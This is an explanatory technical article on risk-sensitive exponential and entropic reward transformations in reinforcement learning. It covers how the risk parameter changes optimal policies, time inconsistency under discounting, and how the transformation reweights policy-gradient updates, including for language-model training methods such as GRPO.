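# How risk-sensitive reward transformations change the way reinforcement learning agents learn

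## What a risk-sensitive reward transformation is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program ordinarily compares actions by their average reward, so an action that earns 1 every time counts as exactly as good as one that earns 40 once in forty attempts and nothing otherwise. A risk-sensitive reward transformation passes the rewards through a curved function, most often an exponential, before the program learns from them. The direction of the curve determines whether the rare 40 or the many zeros dominate the average, and therefore which action the program prefers.

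### The parts of a learning agent

A program that steers a parcel-delivery robot through an office building is an example of an agent. At every step the agent is in some state (where the robot stands, whether the lift is free) and picks an action (wait for the lift, take the ramp), which leads to a new state and a reward. The reward might be −1 for each minute and +20 on delivery. One delivery is an episode, and the return, R, is the total reward of the episode, so an eight-minute delivery has a return of 20 − 8 = 12. Many algorithms also discount rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

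The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It usually gives each action a probability (lift 60%, ramp 40%) that depends on adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The value function gives the average return the agent will collect from each state onward if it follows its policy.

The agent has to estimate those values, and it can do so before a delivery ends. Suppose the current estimate for the lobby is 12. The robot spends a minute, receives a reward of −1, and reaches an open lift, a state with an estimated value of 14. The new estimate for the lobby is −1 + 14 = 13. The difference of +1 between the new and old estimates is the temporal-difference (TD) error, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the distance between the value function's prediction and what actually occurred. The algorithm then raises the lobby's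 value by a fraction of this error.

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy itself. After an episode they change the parameters in proportion to

(R − b) · ∇ log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest. The number b is the baseline, and the whole weight R − b is the advantage. With b = 12, a delivery by the ramp that returns 15 has an advantage of +3 and makes the ramp more likely next time, while a delivery by the lift that returns 10 has an advantage of −2 and makes the lift less likely. With b = 0 both deliveries would push up the probability of whatever the robot had just done, and the ramp would pull ahead only once many episodes had averaged out.

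The baseline b changes these individual updates but not their average. Probabilities sum to one, so the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own actions is zero, and multiplying it by a fixed b still gives zero. A common choice for b is the value of the current state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses it in its version of REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm.

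### Two exponential objectives

An ordinary agent maximizes E[R], the expected return. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, work with two replacements for it:

exponential utility: E[exp(βR)] / β

entropic risk objective: (1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

The risk parameter β sets the curvature. A positive β makes the curve convex, so it is steeper at high returns and the agent is risk-seeking. A negative β makes the curve concave, so it is flatter at high returns and the agent is risk-averse. Dividing by β keeps the curve rising in both cases.

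The logarithm is an increasing function, so both objectives rank policies in the same order and have the same optimum. It also puts the entropic objective in units of reward. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this objective is a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed reward that the agent values as much as the gamble. By the chain rule, the gradient of the entropic objective equals the gradient of the exponential utility divided by E[exp(βR)], which changes as the policy improves. Two learners with the same learning rate, one on each objective, would therefore move toward the same policy with different step sizes, and the difference would change during training.

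*Finding equilibria* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2025) gives an example in which a player chooses between $1 for certain and a ticket that pays $40 with probability 1/40 and otherwise nothing. The ticket has a mean of 1 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 39. The formulas give the following results for the ticket at three values of β.

| β | E[exp(βR)] | Exponential utility | Entropic risk objective | Mean + (β/2) × variance |
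|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.975 | −9.75 | $0.25 | −$0.95 |
| 0.001 | 1.001 | 1001.02 | $1.02 | $1.02 |
| 0.1 | 2.340 | 23.40 | $8.50 | $2.95 |

The player with β = −0.1 would sell the ticket for $0.25, while the player with β = 0.1 would want at least $8.50. The exponential utilities in the third column rank gambles correctly within a row, but they are not dollar amounts and cannot be compared between rows.

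The last column comes from an expansion that papers on the subject often use to explain what the exponential does. Write exp(βR) as 1 + βR + β²R²/2 + …, take the average, then take the logarithm using log(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2, and divide by β. The result is

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)] = E[R] + (β/2) Var[R] + terms of order β² and higher.

As β goes to 0, only the mean matters, and the agent is risk-neutral. For small β, the agent approximately adds a bonus for variance to the mean or subtracts a penalty, depending on the sign of β. This approximation, which uses only the mean and variance, is reasonable only while the magnitude of β times the spread of the returns stays well below 1. In the lottery example, at β = −0.1, the formula gives the ticket a value of minus 95 cents, although the ticket can never lose money. The formula omits the skewness and all the higher moments of the return, which are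 not negligible for a lopsided gamble.

At extreme values of β, the entropic objective barely depends on how likely each outcome is. Let M be the highest possible return and p its probability. For positive β, E[exp(βR)] lies between p·exp(βM) and exp(βM), so the objective lies between M + (log p)/β and M. As β goes to plus infinity, the objective therefore approaches M. At β = 1, the lottery ticket is already worth $36.31. By the same argument, as β goes to minus infinity the objective approaches the worst possible return, which is $0 for the ticket. Brice and colleagues call players at these limits extreme optimists and extreme pessimists, and point out that neither cares how likely the decisive outcome is, as long as it is possible. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use positive β to move a language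 model's training objective from the average reward towards the maximum.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because only the product βR enters the exponential. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes the agent's preferences in the same way as multiplying β by ten. Noorani and colleagues use β = ±0.1 on a pole-balancing task in which a long episode can return several dozen points, so βR can exceed 5 in magnitude. In Jiang and colleagues' toy problem, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so βR stays at or below 4 even when β = 4.

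Papers also differ on the sign of the exponent. Noorani and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, write it as above, with positive β for risk-seeking. Brice and colleagues put a minus sign in the exponent, which makes a positive parameter risk-averse. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) also use a minus sign but keep the letter β, so their 0.5 is −0.5 in the formulas above. All values of β below follow those formulas, even where the original paper uses the opposite sign.

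Experiments often evaluate cautious agents by a different measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes, so CVaR at 10% is the average over the worst tenth. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) write in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* that practitioners tend to prefer CVaR because α is easier to interpret than β, but CVaR is much harder to optimize in tasks with many steps.

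### From planning to learning

The exponential owes its prominence to a paper on planning, Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions and rewards, and the probability of every move from one state to another. In their survey *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe the paper as the first work in the field and the source of its name, and note that many authors still use "risk-sensitive" to mean "entropic". Howard and Matheson maximized the certainty equivalent for an agent whose attitude to risk stays constant, using value iteration for tasks of finite length and policy iteration for endless ones. Both methods compute the best policy from known probabilities, so neither involves learning.

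The exponential is distinctive because its risk attitude doesn't depend on the reward already collected. If the robot has already collected a reward c, then exp(β(c + R)) = exp(βc) · exp(βR), and the factor exp(βc) multiplies every remaining option equally. Minutes already lost therefore don't affect whether the ramp or the lift is the better choice now, and a planner can work backwards from the end of the task, one state at a time. A square root applied to the return lacks this property, so the planner would have to track the running total as part of the state. Marthe and colleagues cite proofs that, among non-linear transformations of the return, only the entropic one allows such step-by-step planning.

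When the probabilities are unknown, an agent has to estimate the entropic objective from samples. This is difficult because the logarithm of a sample average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average. Granados and Pacheco attribute the long dominance of known-model methods to this problem. In the extreme case, each estimate uses a single episode with return R. The estimate is then (1/β) log exp(βR), which is just R, so the mean of a thousand such estimates is an estimate of the ordinary expected return and is no longer sensitive to risk.

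Researchers have found several ways around this. Noorani and colleagues drop the logarithm and learn from exp(βR) directly, which doesn't change the optimum. In *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026) present two algorithms, one of which keeps the logarithm. That algorithm is related to Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state from observed moves. It also estimates the average inside the logarithm, and it updates this estimate faster than the action values, which depend on it. Thoppe and colleagues prove that both estimates converge.

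### Where to apply the curve

The transformations described so far apply a nonlinear function to the whole return. A programmer can also apply one to each step's reward, the TD error or the probability of success, and these are different interventions even when the function is the same.

Applying the exponential to each reward instead of to the return can change which episodes the agent prefers, even in a task with no risk. An episode with rewards of 2 and then 0 has the same return as one with rewards of 1 and then 1, so a curve on the return treats them alike. With β = 1 and the exponential on each reward, the first scores e² + 1 = 8.39 and the second e + e = 5.44, so the agent prefers the episode with its reward concentrated in one step. A step with zero reward also scores exp(0) = 1, so an agent with positive β can raise its total by taking extra steps with no reward unless the designer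 subtracts that 1. Noorani and colleagues warn that, in their setting, exponentiating the reward inside an ordinary value update gives only the ordinary algorithm with different rewards, not their risk-sensitive algorithm.

A nonlinear function applied to the TD error acts on every surprise during learning, good or bad. According to the abstract of *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning*, which builds such agents to mimic human choices, this effectively transforms the task's transition probabilities as well as its rewards.

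Curves on the success probability are used for tasks where an answer is either right (reward 1) or wrong (reward 0), such as a language model solving math problems. Applying a curve to a two-valued reward just rescales it, since a straight line can join any two points, but applying one to p, the probability that the model answers a question correctly, can change the objective. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular training algorithms do this implicitly. Plain REINFORCE maximizes p itself, averaged over questions. Training only on the correct samples comes close to maximizing log p. GRPO, which scores each answer against a group of answers to the same question and divides by the group's standard deviation, comes close to maximizing the arcsine of √p.

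The entropic objective also becomes a curve of this kind. For right-or-wrong rewards it equals (1/β) log(1 + (exp(β) − 1)p). When β is positive, the exponential is convex in the return, but taking the logarithm of its expectation gives a function that is concave in p. Calling a method "convex" or "concave" without naming the variable can therefore get its shape backwards.

### Optimum and learning dynamics

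When β went from −0.1 to 0.1, the lottery ticket went from being worth less than the sure dollar to being worth more. This changes the optimum, so even a perfect planner with unlimited computing time would choose differently. The same curve can also change the learning dynamics, meaning the path an algorithm takes from its starting policy towards an optimum and how fast it moves, even when the optimum stays the same. Davis and Recht make this point for success probabilities. If the model is expressive enough to answer every question correctly with certainty, every increasing curve has its maximum at p = 1, and the choice of curve can affect only how the model gets there.

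Jiang and colleagues built a toy problem that separates the two effects. The agent picks one of 100 options, each with a fixed reward. The best option gives 1.0. A second peak some distance away gives 0.6, and the starting policy puts nearly all its probability there. Because the rewards are fixed, always picking the best option is optimal for every β. The ordinary learner, with β = 0, nonetheless settled on the 0.6 option, as did the other learners with β below 4. Those with β of 4 or more found the best option, though raising β further eventually made them slower to find it.

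## When the transformation changes the best policy and when it does not

The lottery ticket and the sure dollar change places as β changes because neither is better at every level of return. The ticket is more likely to pay over $2, the dollar is more likely to pay over 50 cents, and the curve determines which of these matters more. If one policy is at least as likely as any other to earn more than x, whatever x is, it stays the best under every increasing curve. To see why, take an increasing curve u and returns that never fall below m. Then

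E[u(R)] = u(m) + ∫ u′(x) · P(R > x) dx, integrating from m upwards.

The slope u′(x) is never negative, so a policy with the highest P(R > x) at every x also has the highest E[u(R)]. Economists say that such a policy first-order stochastically dominates the others. The argument covers both exponential objectives because they rank policies in the same order.

### Where the optimum stays the same

If nothing in a task is random, the best policies are the same for every β. A given sequence of actions then always earns the same return. Let M be the highest return that any sequence earns. A policy that always follows a sequence with return M scores u(M). A policy that mixes sequences scores an average of values of u, none of them above u(M), so it scores u(M) only if every sequence it might follow has return M.

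The ranking of the other policies can still change. For example, one policy might pick an option worth 1 half the time and an option worth 0 otherwise, while another always picks an option worth 0.6. The first policy ranks lower at β = 0, where its value is 0.5, but higher at β = 4, where its entropic value is 0.83. A learner's policy is imperfect for most of training, so these rankings affect which policies it passes through as it learns. The optimum could also depend on β if the designer kept the policy random, for instance by permanently reserving 10% of its actions for exploration.

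With right-or-wrong rewards on a single question, the return is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives

E[exp(βR)] / β = 1/β + p · (exp(β) − 1)/β.

The factor multiplying p is positive for both signs of β (13.4 at β = 4 and 0.245 at β = −4), so the policy with the highest p is best for every β, even if the model can never get p above 0.7. With many questions, a model flexible enough to reach p = 1 on all of them has the same optimum under every increasing curve, as Davis and Recht observed.

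Learners whose objectives share an optimum can still end with different policies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model can reach p = 1 and earn the maximum reward either by repeating one correct answer or by spreading its probability over all the correct answers, and that plain REINFORCE has no mechanism for preferring one to the other.

A penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which many training methods for language models include, breaks these ties but also ends the invariance. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes such a penalty combined with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and finds a single best policy for each question. If the penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another), and h(p) is the curve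 on the success probability, setting the derivative to zero gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + h′(p)/λ,

where p₀ is the reference model's success probability. Take p₀ = 0.2 and λ = 0.5. Maximizing p itself brings the model to p = 0.65, while maximizing pass@4 brings it only to 0.46. Above that point a further rise in p adds too little to pass@4 to pay for the extra drift.

A β close enough to zero also leaves the best policy unchanged, even when outcomes are random. By Hoeffding's lemma, the entropic value of a return that varies over a range of width w differs from its mean by at most |β|w²/8. A policy whose mean return exceeds that of every other policy by at least Δ therefore remains the best as long as |β| is below 8Δ/w². *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2026) proves a related result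 for discounted tasks with finitely many states and actions. On each side of β = 0 there is an interval in which one unchanging policy is optimal, and this policy is also optimal for a risk-neutral agent. If several policies tie for the highest mean, a slightly negative β selects the one with the lowest variance.

Their main example shows how wide the interval can be. An agent repeatedly enters a lottery with a prize of 7. It can pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning, enter free with a 50% chance, or receive 1 and enter with a 20% chance. Paying has the highest mean reward, 4.6, compared with 3.5 for entering free and 2.4 for receiving 1. When every lottery counts equally, paying remains the best choice for all β between about −0.67 and 0.43.

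### Too little capacity for every task

A model often can't answer every question correctly, because it uses the same parameters for all of them and improving on one question can reduce accuracy on another. Suppose training can produce either a specialist, which answers question A correctly 90% of the time and question B 10% of the time, or a generalist, which answers each correctly 45% of the time. The table shows the value of each objective, calculated separately for each question and then averaged.

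| Objective for each question | Specialist | Generalist | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability p | 0.500 | 0.450 | Specialist |
| log p | −1.204 | −0.799 | Generalist |
| pass@4 | 0.672 | 0.908 | Generalist |
| Entropic risk objective, β = 4 | 0.718 | 0.806 | Generalist |
| Entropic risk objective, β = −4 | 0.282 | 0.146 | Specialist |

The specialist scores higher under the risk-averse objective because the entropic objective is convex in p for negative β, so uneven success rates score higher than equal ones with the same average. If the generalist improved to 52% on both questions, it would then have the higher plain average, but the specialist would still score higher under the objective with β = −4, by 0.282 to 0.179. "Risk-averse" here refers to uncertainty in the reward for a single answer, and doesn't mean that the model will avoid failing badly on some questions.

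Averaging the exponential utility over both questions gives a linear function of the average p, so the best policy is always the same as in the first row. The trade-off between questions depends on β only if we take the logarithm for each question before averaging.

### A task with a rare disaster

Thoppe and colleagues illustrate the effect of random outcomes with a task that has two states, a good state and a trap. In the good state, the agent can choose a safe action, which earns 0 and keeps it there, or a risky one, which earns 1 but has a 1% chance of sending it to the trap. Once in the trap, it receives a reward of −10 at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, those rewards add up to −10/(1 − 0.9) = −100.

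A risk-neutral agent that always takes the risk has a value V that satisfies

V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.99V + 0.01 × (−100)) = 0.1 + 0.891V,

so V = 0.1/0.109 = 0.917. Playing safe for one step and then taking the risk is worth 0.9 × 0.917 = 0.826, so the agent takes the risk at once.

For the cautious agent, Thoppe and colleagues replace the average over next states by the entropic certainty equivalent with β = −0.1. If the agent plays safe after the first step, the good state is worth 0, and taking the risk once is worth

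1 + 0.9 × (1/−0.1) × log(0.99 × exp(0) + 0.01 × exp(10)).

Since exp(10) is 22,026, the trap contributes 220.26 to the sum inside the logarithm, while the outcome with 99% probability contributes 0.99. The logarithm of 221.25 is 5.399, and the risky policy's value is 1 − 48.59 = −47.59. Always playing safe has a value of 0, so the optimal policy has changed.

This agent would accept a certain loss of 47 to avoid a single attempt that has a slightly positive mean. The mean-variance approximation would value the attempt at about −4.4, but it is unreliable for so large a loss. A much less cautious agent would also change its policy. If β applies to the whole discounted return, never taking the risk becomes better than always taking it once β falls to about −0.004.

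### Curving each step's reward instead of the total

Curving each step's reward can change the best policy even when nothing is random, as the episodes with rewards of 2 and 0 or 1 and 1 showed. When outcomes are random, it also does not account for how losses accumulate. Osogami (2012), in *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost*, compares two payment plans. Plan A costs $1,000 today for certain. Plan B has a 4.75% chance of costing $1,000 every day for 20 days and otherwise costs nothing. B has the lower mean cost, $950, but it could cost $20,000 in total, so a cautious person could reasonably choose A.

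No curve applied to the daily payments can make plan A the better choice. Let d be the disutility of paying $1,000 on one day, with zero disutility for paying nothing. Plan A scores d, and plan B scores 20 × 0.0475 × d = 0.95d without discounting and less with it, so B looks better however steep the curve is. This calculation includes the small chance of a $1,000 cost on each of the twenty days, but not the fact that all twenty payments occur together. A curve applied to the total does account for this. With β = −0.1 per thousand dollars, B is as bad as a certain payment of about $2,650, which is worse than A's $1,000.

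The same thing happens in the two-state task. With β = −0.1, transforming each reward as (exp(βr) − 1)/β makes taking the risk once worth −0.59 instead of −47.59, because the exponential acts on each loss of 10 separately rather than on the accumulated loss of 100. If there is no discounting and only one step of an episode has a nonzero reward, as when a language model receives a score for its final answer, the two methods agree.

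### How discounting makes the agent change its mind

Curving the total has a drawback of its own when later rewards count for less. Split the return into the first reward r and the return R′ from the next state onward:

exp(β(r + γR′)) = exp(βr) · exp((βγ)R′).

The effective risk parameter is βγ after one step, βγ² after two, and so on. *RASR* (2022) notes that an optimal policy for the discounted return therefore becomes less risk-averse over time and may have to choose different actions in the same state at different times.

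In the repeated lottery, with β = −1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the best plan is to take the payment and the 20% chance in the first four lotteries, then pay for the 80% chance in all later ones. Bäuerle and colleagues calculate that this plan is worth 22.8, compared with 21.4 for the best plan that never changes.

Such plans are time-inconsistent. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call a problem time-consistent if solving it again later, after some outcomes are known, leaves the original plan optimal. Osogami gives an example in which the agent's preference reverses without new information. Bill X has a 30% chance of costing $1,000 in one year, and bill Y has a 10% chance of costing $2,000 in two years. With an annual discount factor of 0.92 and β = −0.001 per dollar, Y is equivalent to a certain cost of $367 today and X to $373, so the agent prefers Y. Just before the year is up, the equivalent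 costs are $425 for Y and $416 for X, so the agent prefers X. Both bills are now a year closer and their discounted amounts are larger, so with the same β the agent treats Y's $2,000 as a more serious risk.

### The recursive objective

A designer can avoid the reversals by using the same risk parameter β at every step. The value of a state is then the immediate reward plus γ times the entropic certainty equivalent of the next state's value. Thoppe and colleagues take this recursive objective from a 1975 paper by Evan Porteus, and their algorithms learn it. It has an optimal policy that doesn't change over time, but it generally differs from the exponential utility of the discounted return.

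Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give an example from the 1970s in which the two objectives lead to different policies. Every other period, the agent chooses between gamble F, which pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and gamble G, which pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. The discount factor is 0.5 per period. A risk-neutral agent always chooses F. With β = −1, an agent using the recursive objective always chooses G, while an agent maximizing the exponential utility of the whole return chooses G the first time and F from then on. The second agent switches because discounting has reduced the payoffs to a quarter of their original value by the second gamble, so F's higher mean now outweighs its larger spread.

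Noorani and colleagues write the gap between the objectives as an error term in their value equation, show that this term is zero when γ = 1, and accept the equation as an approximation when γ is close to 1. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Thoppe and colleagues instead state as a theorem that the two objectives are equal for every unchanging policy.

Jensen's inequality settles the matter. Write Y for exp(βR′). The direct objective, which curves the whole discounted return, needs the average of Y^γ. The recursive objective first averages Y given the next state and only then raises the result to the power γ. For γ below 1 this power is a concave function, and the average of a concave function is never more than the function of the average, so

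E[Y^γ | next state] ≤ (E[Y | next state])^γ.

Repeating the step along the episode shows that the direct average of the exponential never exceeds the recursive one. They are equal if γ = 1, or if nothing random remains once the next state is known. When β is negative, a smaller average means a higher value, so a policy's value is never higher under the recursive objective than under the direct one, and the recursive objective exaggerates caution. When β is positive, the policy's value is never lower under the recursive objective, which exaggerates boldness.

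Thoppe and colleagues prove this inequality correctly, but equality also requires the reverse. To prove the reverse, they apply Jensen's inequality in a way that only raises an upper bound on the recursive average, so it can't show that the recursive average is at most the direct one. Their own two-state task is a counterexample. In the table, the direct objective uses β = −0.1/0.9 on the whole return so that both objectives apply −0.1 to the return after the first step.

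| Policy | Expected return | Direct entropic value | Recursive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never take the risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take it once, then play safe | 0.100 | −47.59 | −47.59 |
| Always take it | 0.917 | −51.5 | −53.6 |
| Play safe for 38 steps, then always take it | 0.017 | 0.009 | −0.98 |

The values for a single attempt agree because all the uncertainty ends after one step. Always taking the risk spreads the uncertainty over many steps, so the values differ. The last row is the optimal policy for the direct objective. After 38 steps, the effective β has shrunk to about −0.002, and the gamble becomes attractive. An agent that re-solved the problem at every step with the original β would postpone the gamble forever.

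*Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, August 2026), a follow-up that shares three authors with the earlier paper, drops the claim of equality. It calls the recursive objective a surrogate and states that the two objectives can rank unchanging policies differently. It attributes this finding to the earlier paper, although that paper's May text states the opposite. The convergence proofs don't depend on the equality, since they concern the recursive equations.

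Naskar and colleagues also bound the gap for tasks that have nonnegative rewards and are sure to end under every unchanging policy. The best averages of the exponential under the two objectives differ by at most K(1 − γ), where K is an upper limit on the expected episode length. Both averages lie between 0 and 1 in these tasks, so at γ = 0.99 the bound is informative when K is 10, where it equals 0.1, but not when K is 100, where it equals 1.

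The surrogate does produce cautious behavior in practice. Naskar and colleagues trained agents to walk along a cliff, with a penalty of 1 for each step and 30 for a fall. The shortest route ran beside the edge, with a 2% chance of slipping, and the longest had no chance of slipping. With a risk parameter close to zero, their simpler algorithm behaved much like ordinary Q-learning, which favored the edge. With strong risk aversion, both their algorithms favored routes farther from the edge.

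If episodes end on their own, a designer can drop discounting. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Petrik and Grand-Clément, 2025) shows that a policy that stays the same over time can then maximize the entropic risk objective, and suggests that total reward may be the better criterion in many risk-averse applications. Without discounting (γ = 1), the direct and recursive objectives are the same.

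### A clean test for learning dynamics

If cautious and bold agents behave differently after training, the cause may be their objectives or the way they learned. An experimenter can rule out the objectives by choosing a task in which every β has the same optimum. A task with fixed rewards works if the policy can choose any option with certainty. A single right-or-wrong question, or a set of questions that the model has the capacity to answer perfectly, also works if training includes no drift penalty. The toy problem with 100 options has the same optimum for every β, so the learners that settled on the second-best peak failed to maximize their own objective.

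Noorani and colleagues' pole-balancing task comes close to meeting these conditions. A controller that never drops the pole earns the highest possible return from every starting position, whatever β is. After training, the agents with β = −0.1, 0 and 0.1 didn't differ significantly in their mean returns or in either tail, as one would expect if all three were approaching the same optimum. They could still differ when tested with poles of a different length, because policies that are equally good on the training task can fail differently on a new one. In the two-state task, by contrast, a cautious agent that never takes the risk may have learned its objective perfectly.

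## How the transformation reweights what the agent learns from

Even when the optimum is the same for every β, the transformation's curve determines how much weight a policy gradient method gives each episode. For an exponential transformation, a few lines of algebra give the new weights.

### The risk-sensitive advantage

Recall that the gradient of the entropic objective is

∇ (1/β) log E[exp(βR)] = (1/β) · ∇E[exp(βR)] / E[exp(βR)].

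The policy itself generates the episodes in this average, so its gradient can be rewritten, using ∇π = π · ∇log π, as E[exp(βR) · ∇log π]. Each episode then has the weight exp(βR)/(β · E[exp(βR)]). Subtracting 1/β as a baseline gives the advantage that Jiang and colleagues derive:

A = (1/β) · (exp(βR)/E[exp(βR)] − 1).

As β approaches 0, the formula becomes R − E[R], the ordinary advantage with the mean return as its baseline. To use the formula in training, Jiang and colleagues replace the expectation with an average over several sampled answers to the same question and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

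Suppose the delivery robot completes five deliveries with returns of 4, 11, 12, 13 and 15. The mean is 11, and the formula gives the following advantages.

| Return | β = −0.5 | β = 0 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −7.40 | −7 | −1.98 |
| 11 | +1.72 | 0 | −1.22 |
| 12 | +1.83 | +1 | −0.71 |
| 13 | +1.90 | +2 | +0.13 |
| 15 | +1.96 | +4 | +3.78 |

With β = −0.5, the four good deliveries have nearly the same advantage, although their returns range from 11 to 15. The cautious robot mostly learns to avoid whatever led to the return of 4, and learns very little about what separates a decent delivery from an excellent one. With β = 0.5, the best delivery gets almost all the positive advantage. The delivery that returned 12 becomes less likely, even though its return was above average.

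The advantage changes sign where the return equals the current policy's entropic value, which is 7.10 for the cautious robot and 12.88 for the bold one. However extreme the return, the advantage can't fall below −1/β (here −2) when β is positive, or rise above 1/|β| when β is negative.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

With right-or-wrong rewards, the entropic objective for one question is the curve given earlier,

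(1/β) log(1 + p(e^β − 1)),

and its derivative with respect to p is the success weight

w(p) = (e^β − 1) / (β(1 + p(e^β − 1))).

The gradient of the objective is w(p) · ∇p, while an ordinary agent follows ∇p alone. Putting the two possible rewards into the advantage formula gives w(p)(1 − p) for a correct answer and −w(p)p for a wrong one. These are the ordinary advantages, 1 − p and −p, multiplied by w(p). The exponential therefore changes how much one question counts relative to another, and how much the same question counts at different stages of training, but not the balance between right and wrong answers to a given question.

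| β | w(0.01) | w(0.5) | w(0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.72 | 0.482 | 0.248 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −4 | 0.248 | 0.482 | 8.72 |

The first and last rows are mirror images because changing the sign of β has the same effect on the weight as replacing p with 1 − p. For every β, the objective rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1, so the average of w over all values of p is 1. A larger weight for hard questions therefore requires a smaller weight for others.

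For β = 4, the slope w falls as p rises, so the curve is concave in p even though the exponential is convex in the reward. A risk-seeking agent responds most to rare high rewards, such as a correct answer to a question that the model gets right 1% of the time. A risk-averse agent gives the most weight to questions that the model almost always gets right, where the rare event is a mistake. With β = −4, a wrong answer to a question that the model gets right 99% of the time has an advantage of −8.64, compared with −0.99 for a neutral agent. A risk-averse agent trained this way therefore learns mostly from the last errors on nearly mastered questions and little from the questions it almost always fails.

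Jiang and colleagues plot the sum of the absolute advantages over 16 answers to one question. The sum peaks at 50% accuracy when β is near zero, and the peak moves towards harder questions as β grows. By the formulas above, the peak is at p = 1/(1 + e^(β/2)), which is 27% for β = 2, 12% for β = 4 and 88% for β = −4.

### How long the same improvement takes

A policy with a single adjustable number θ shows what these weights do to the speed of learning. Let the policy answer one question correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), so that dp/dθ = p(1 − p). Gradient ascent changes θ at the rate w(p) · p(1 − p), and the chain rule contributes another factor of p(1 − p):

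dp/dt = w(p) · [p(1 − p)]².

At a learning rate of 0.1, one unit of t corresponds to ten updates. The time to get from one success rate to another is the integral of 1/(w(p)[p(1 − p)]²) between them. For a neutral agent, this integral is the change in 2 log(p/(1 − p)) − 1/p + 1/(1 − p).

| β | From 0.01 to 0.5 | From 0.5 to 0.99 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 418 | 449 |
| 0 | 108 | 108 | 216 |
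| −4 | 418 | 30 | 449 |

All three agents pass through the same policies on the way to the same optimum, p = 1, and differ only in when they reach each one. At t = 100, their success rates are 0.94 for β = 4, 0.16 for β = 0 and 0.013 for β = −4. An experimenter who stopped training there might conclude that the cautious agent (β = −4) had learned a different and much worse policy.

The ranking also depends on the target. Reaching p = 0.9 takes 72 units with β = 4, 121 with β = 0 and 432 with β = −4. The risk-seeking agent stays ahead of the neutral one until p is about 0.96. To reach 0.99, both risk-sensitive agents need about twice as long as the neutral agent.

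The calculation assumes exact gradients, a single question and plain gradient ascent. When several questions share parameters, the weights also change the direction of each update, because they determine which question has more influence when two would move the parameters in opposite directions.

### What the outer logarithm does

All of this reweighting comes from the logarithm outside the expectation. Without it, the objective is the exponential utility. For right-or-wrong rewards, this is linear in p, with a slope of 13.4 for β = 4 and 0.245 for β = −4. Every question then has the same weight throughout training, as in ordinary REINFORCE, and β only scales the step size.

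In the one-parameter example, each half of the journey would take 8 units with β = 4 and 441 with β = −4. The cautious agent (β = −4) would seem to learn 55 times more slowly, but a neutral agent would produce identical learning curves if its learning rate were reduced or increased by the same factor.

Even this difference would disappear in many programs, because they use Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the typical recent size of that parameter's gradient. Multiplying every gradient by 13.4 also multiplies the divisor by 13.4, so the two factors cancel, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam would also cancel much of the effect of w(p) in the single-question example, since w only changes the speed there. It can't cancel the differences between questions in the same batch, because their gradients are added before Adam rescales them.

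When returns take more than two values, dropping the logarithm has a smaller effect. An episode that returns 15 counts exp(4β) times as much as one that returns 11, with or without the logarithm. For a single task, the logarithm changes only the step size.

### Other training rules on the same scale

Many algorithms for training language models are defined without reference to risk but still have a success weight. Davis and Recht give a general way to find it. Suppose an algorithm samples M answers to a question and multiplies each answer's gradient by b(s) if the answer is correct and by a(s) if it is wrong, where s is the number of correct answers among the other M − 1. The success weight is the average of b(s) − a(s) over the random value of s.

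Plain REINFORCE has b = 1 and a = 0, so its weight is always 1. Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and averages over the correct ones, so b(s) = M/(s + 1) and a = 0. The average works out to

w(p) = (1 − (1 − p)^M)/p,

which approaches 1/p, the slope of log p, as M grows. Davis and Recht also give a version whose average gradient is exactly that of log p. It keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of correct answers, however long that takes.

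With very large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), the slope of 2 arcsin √p. Dividing by the variance instead gives a curve close to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

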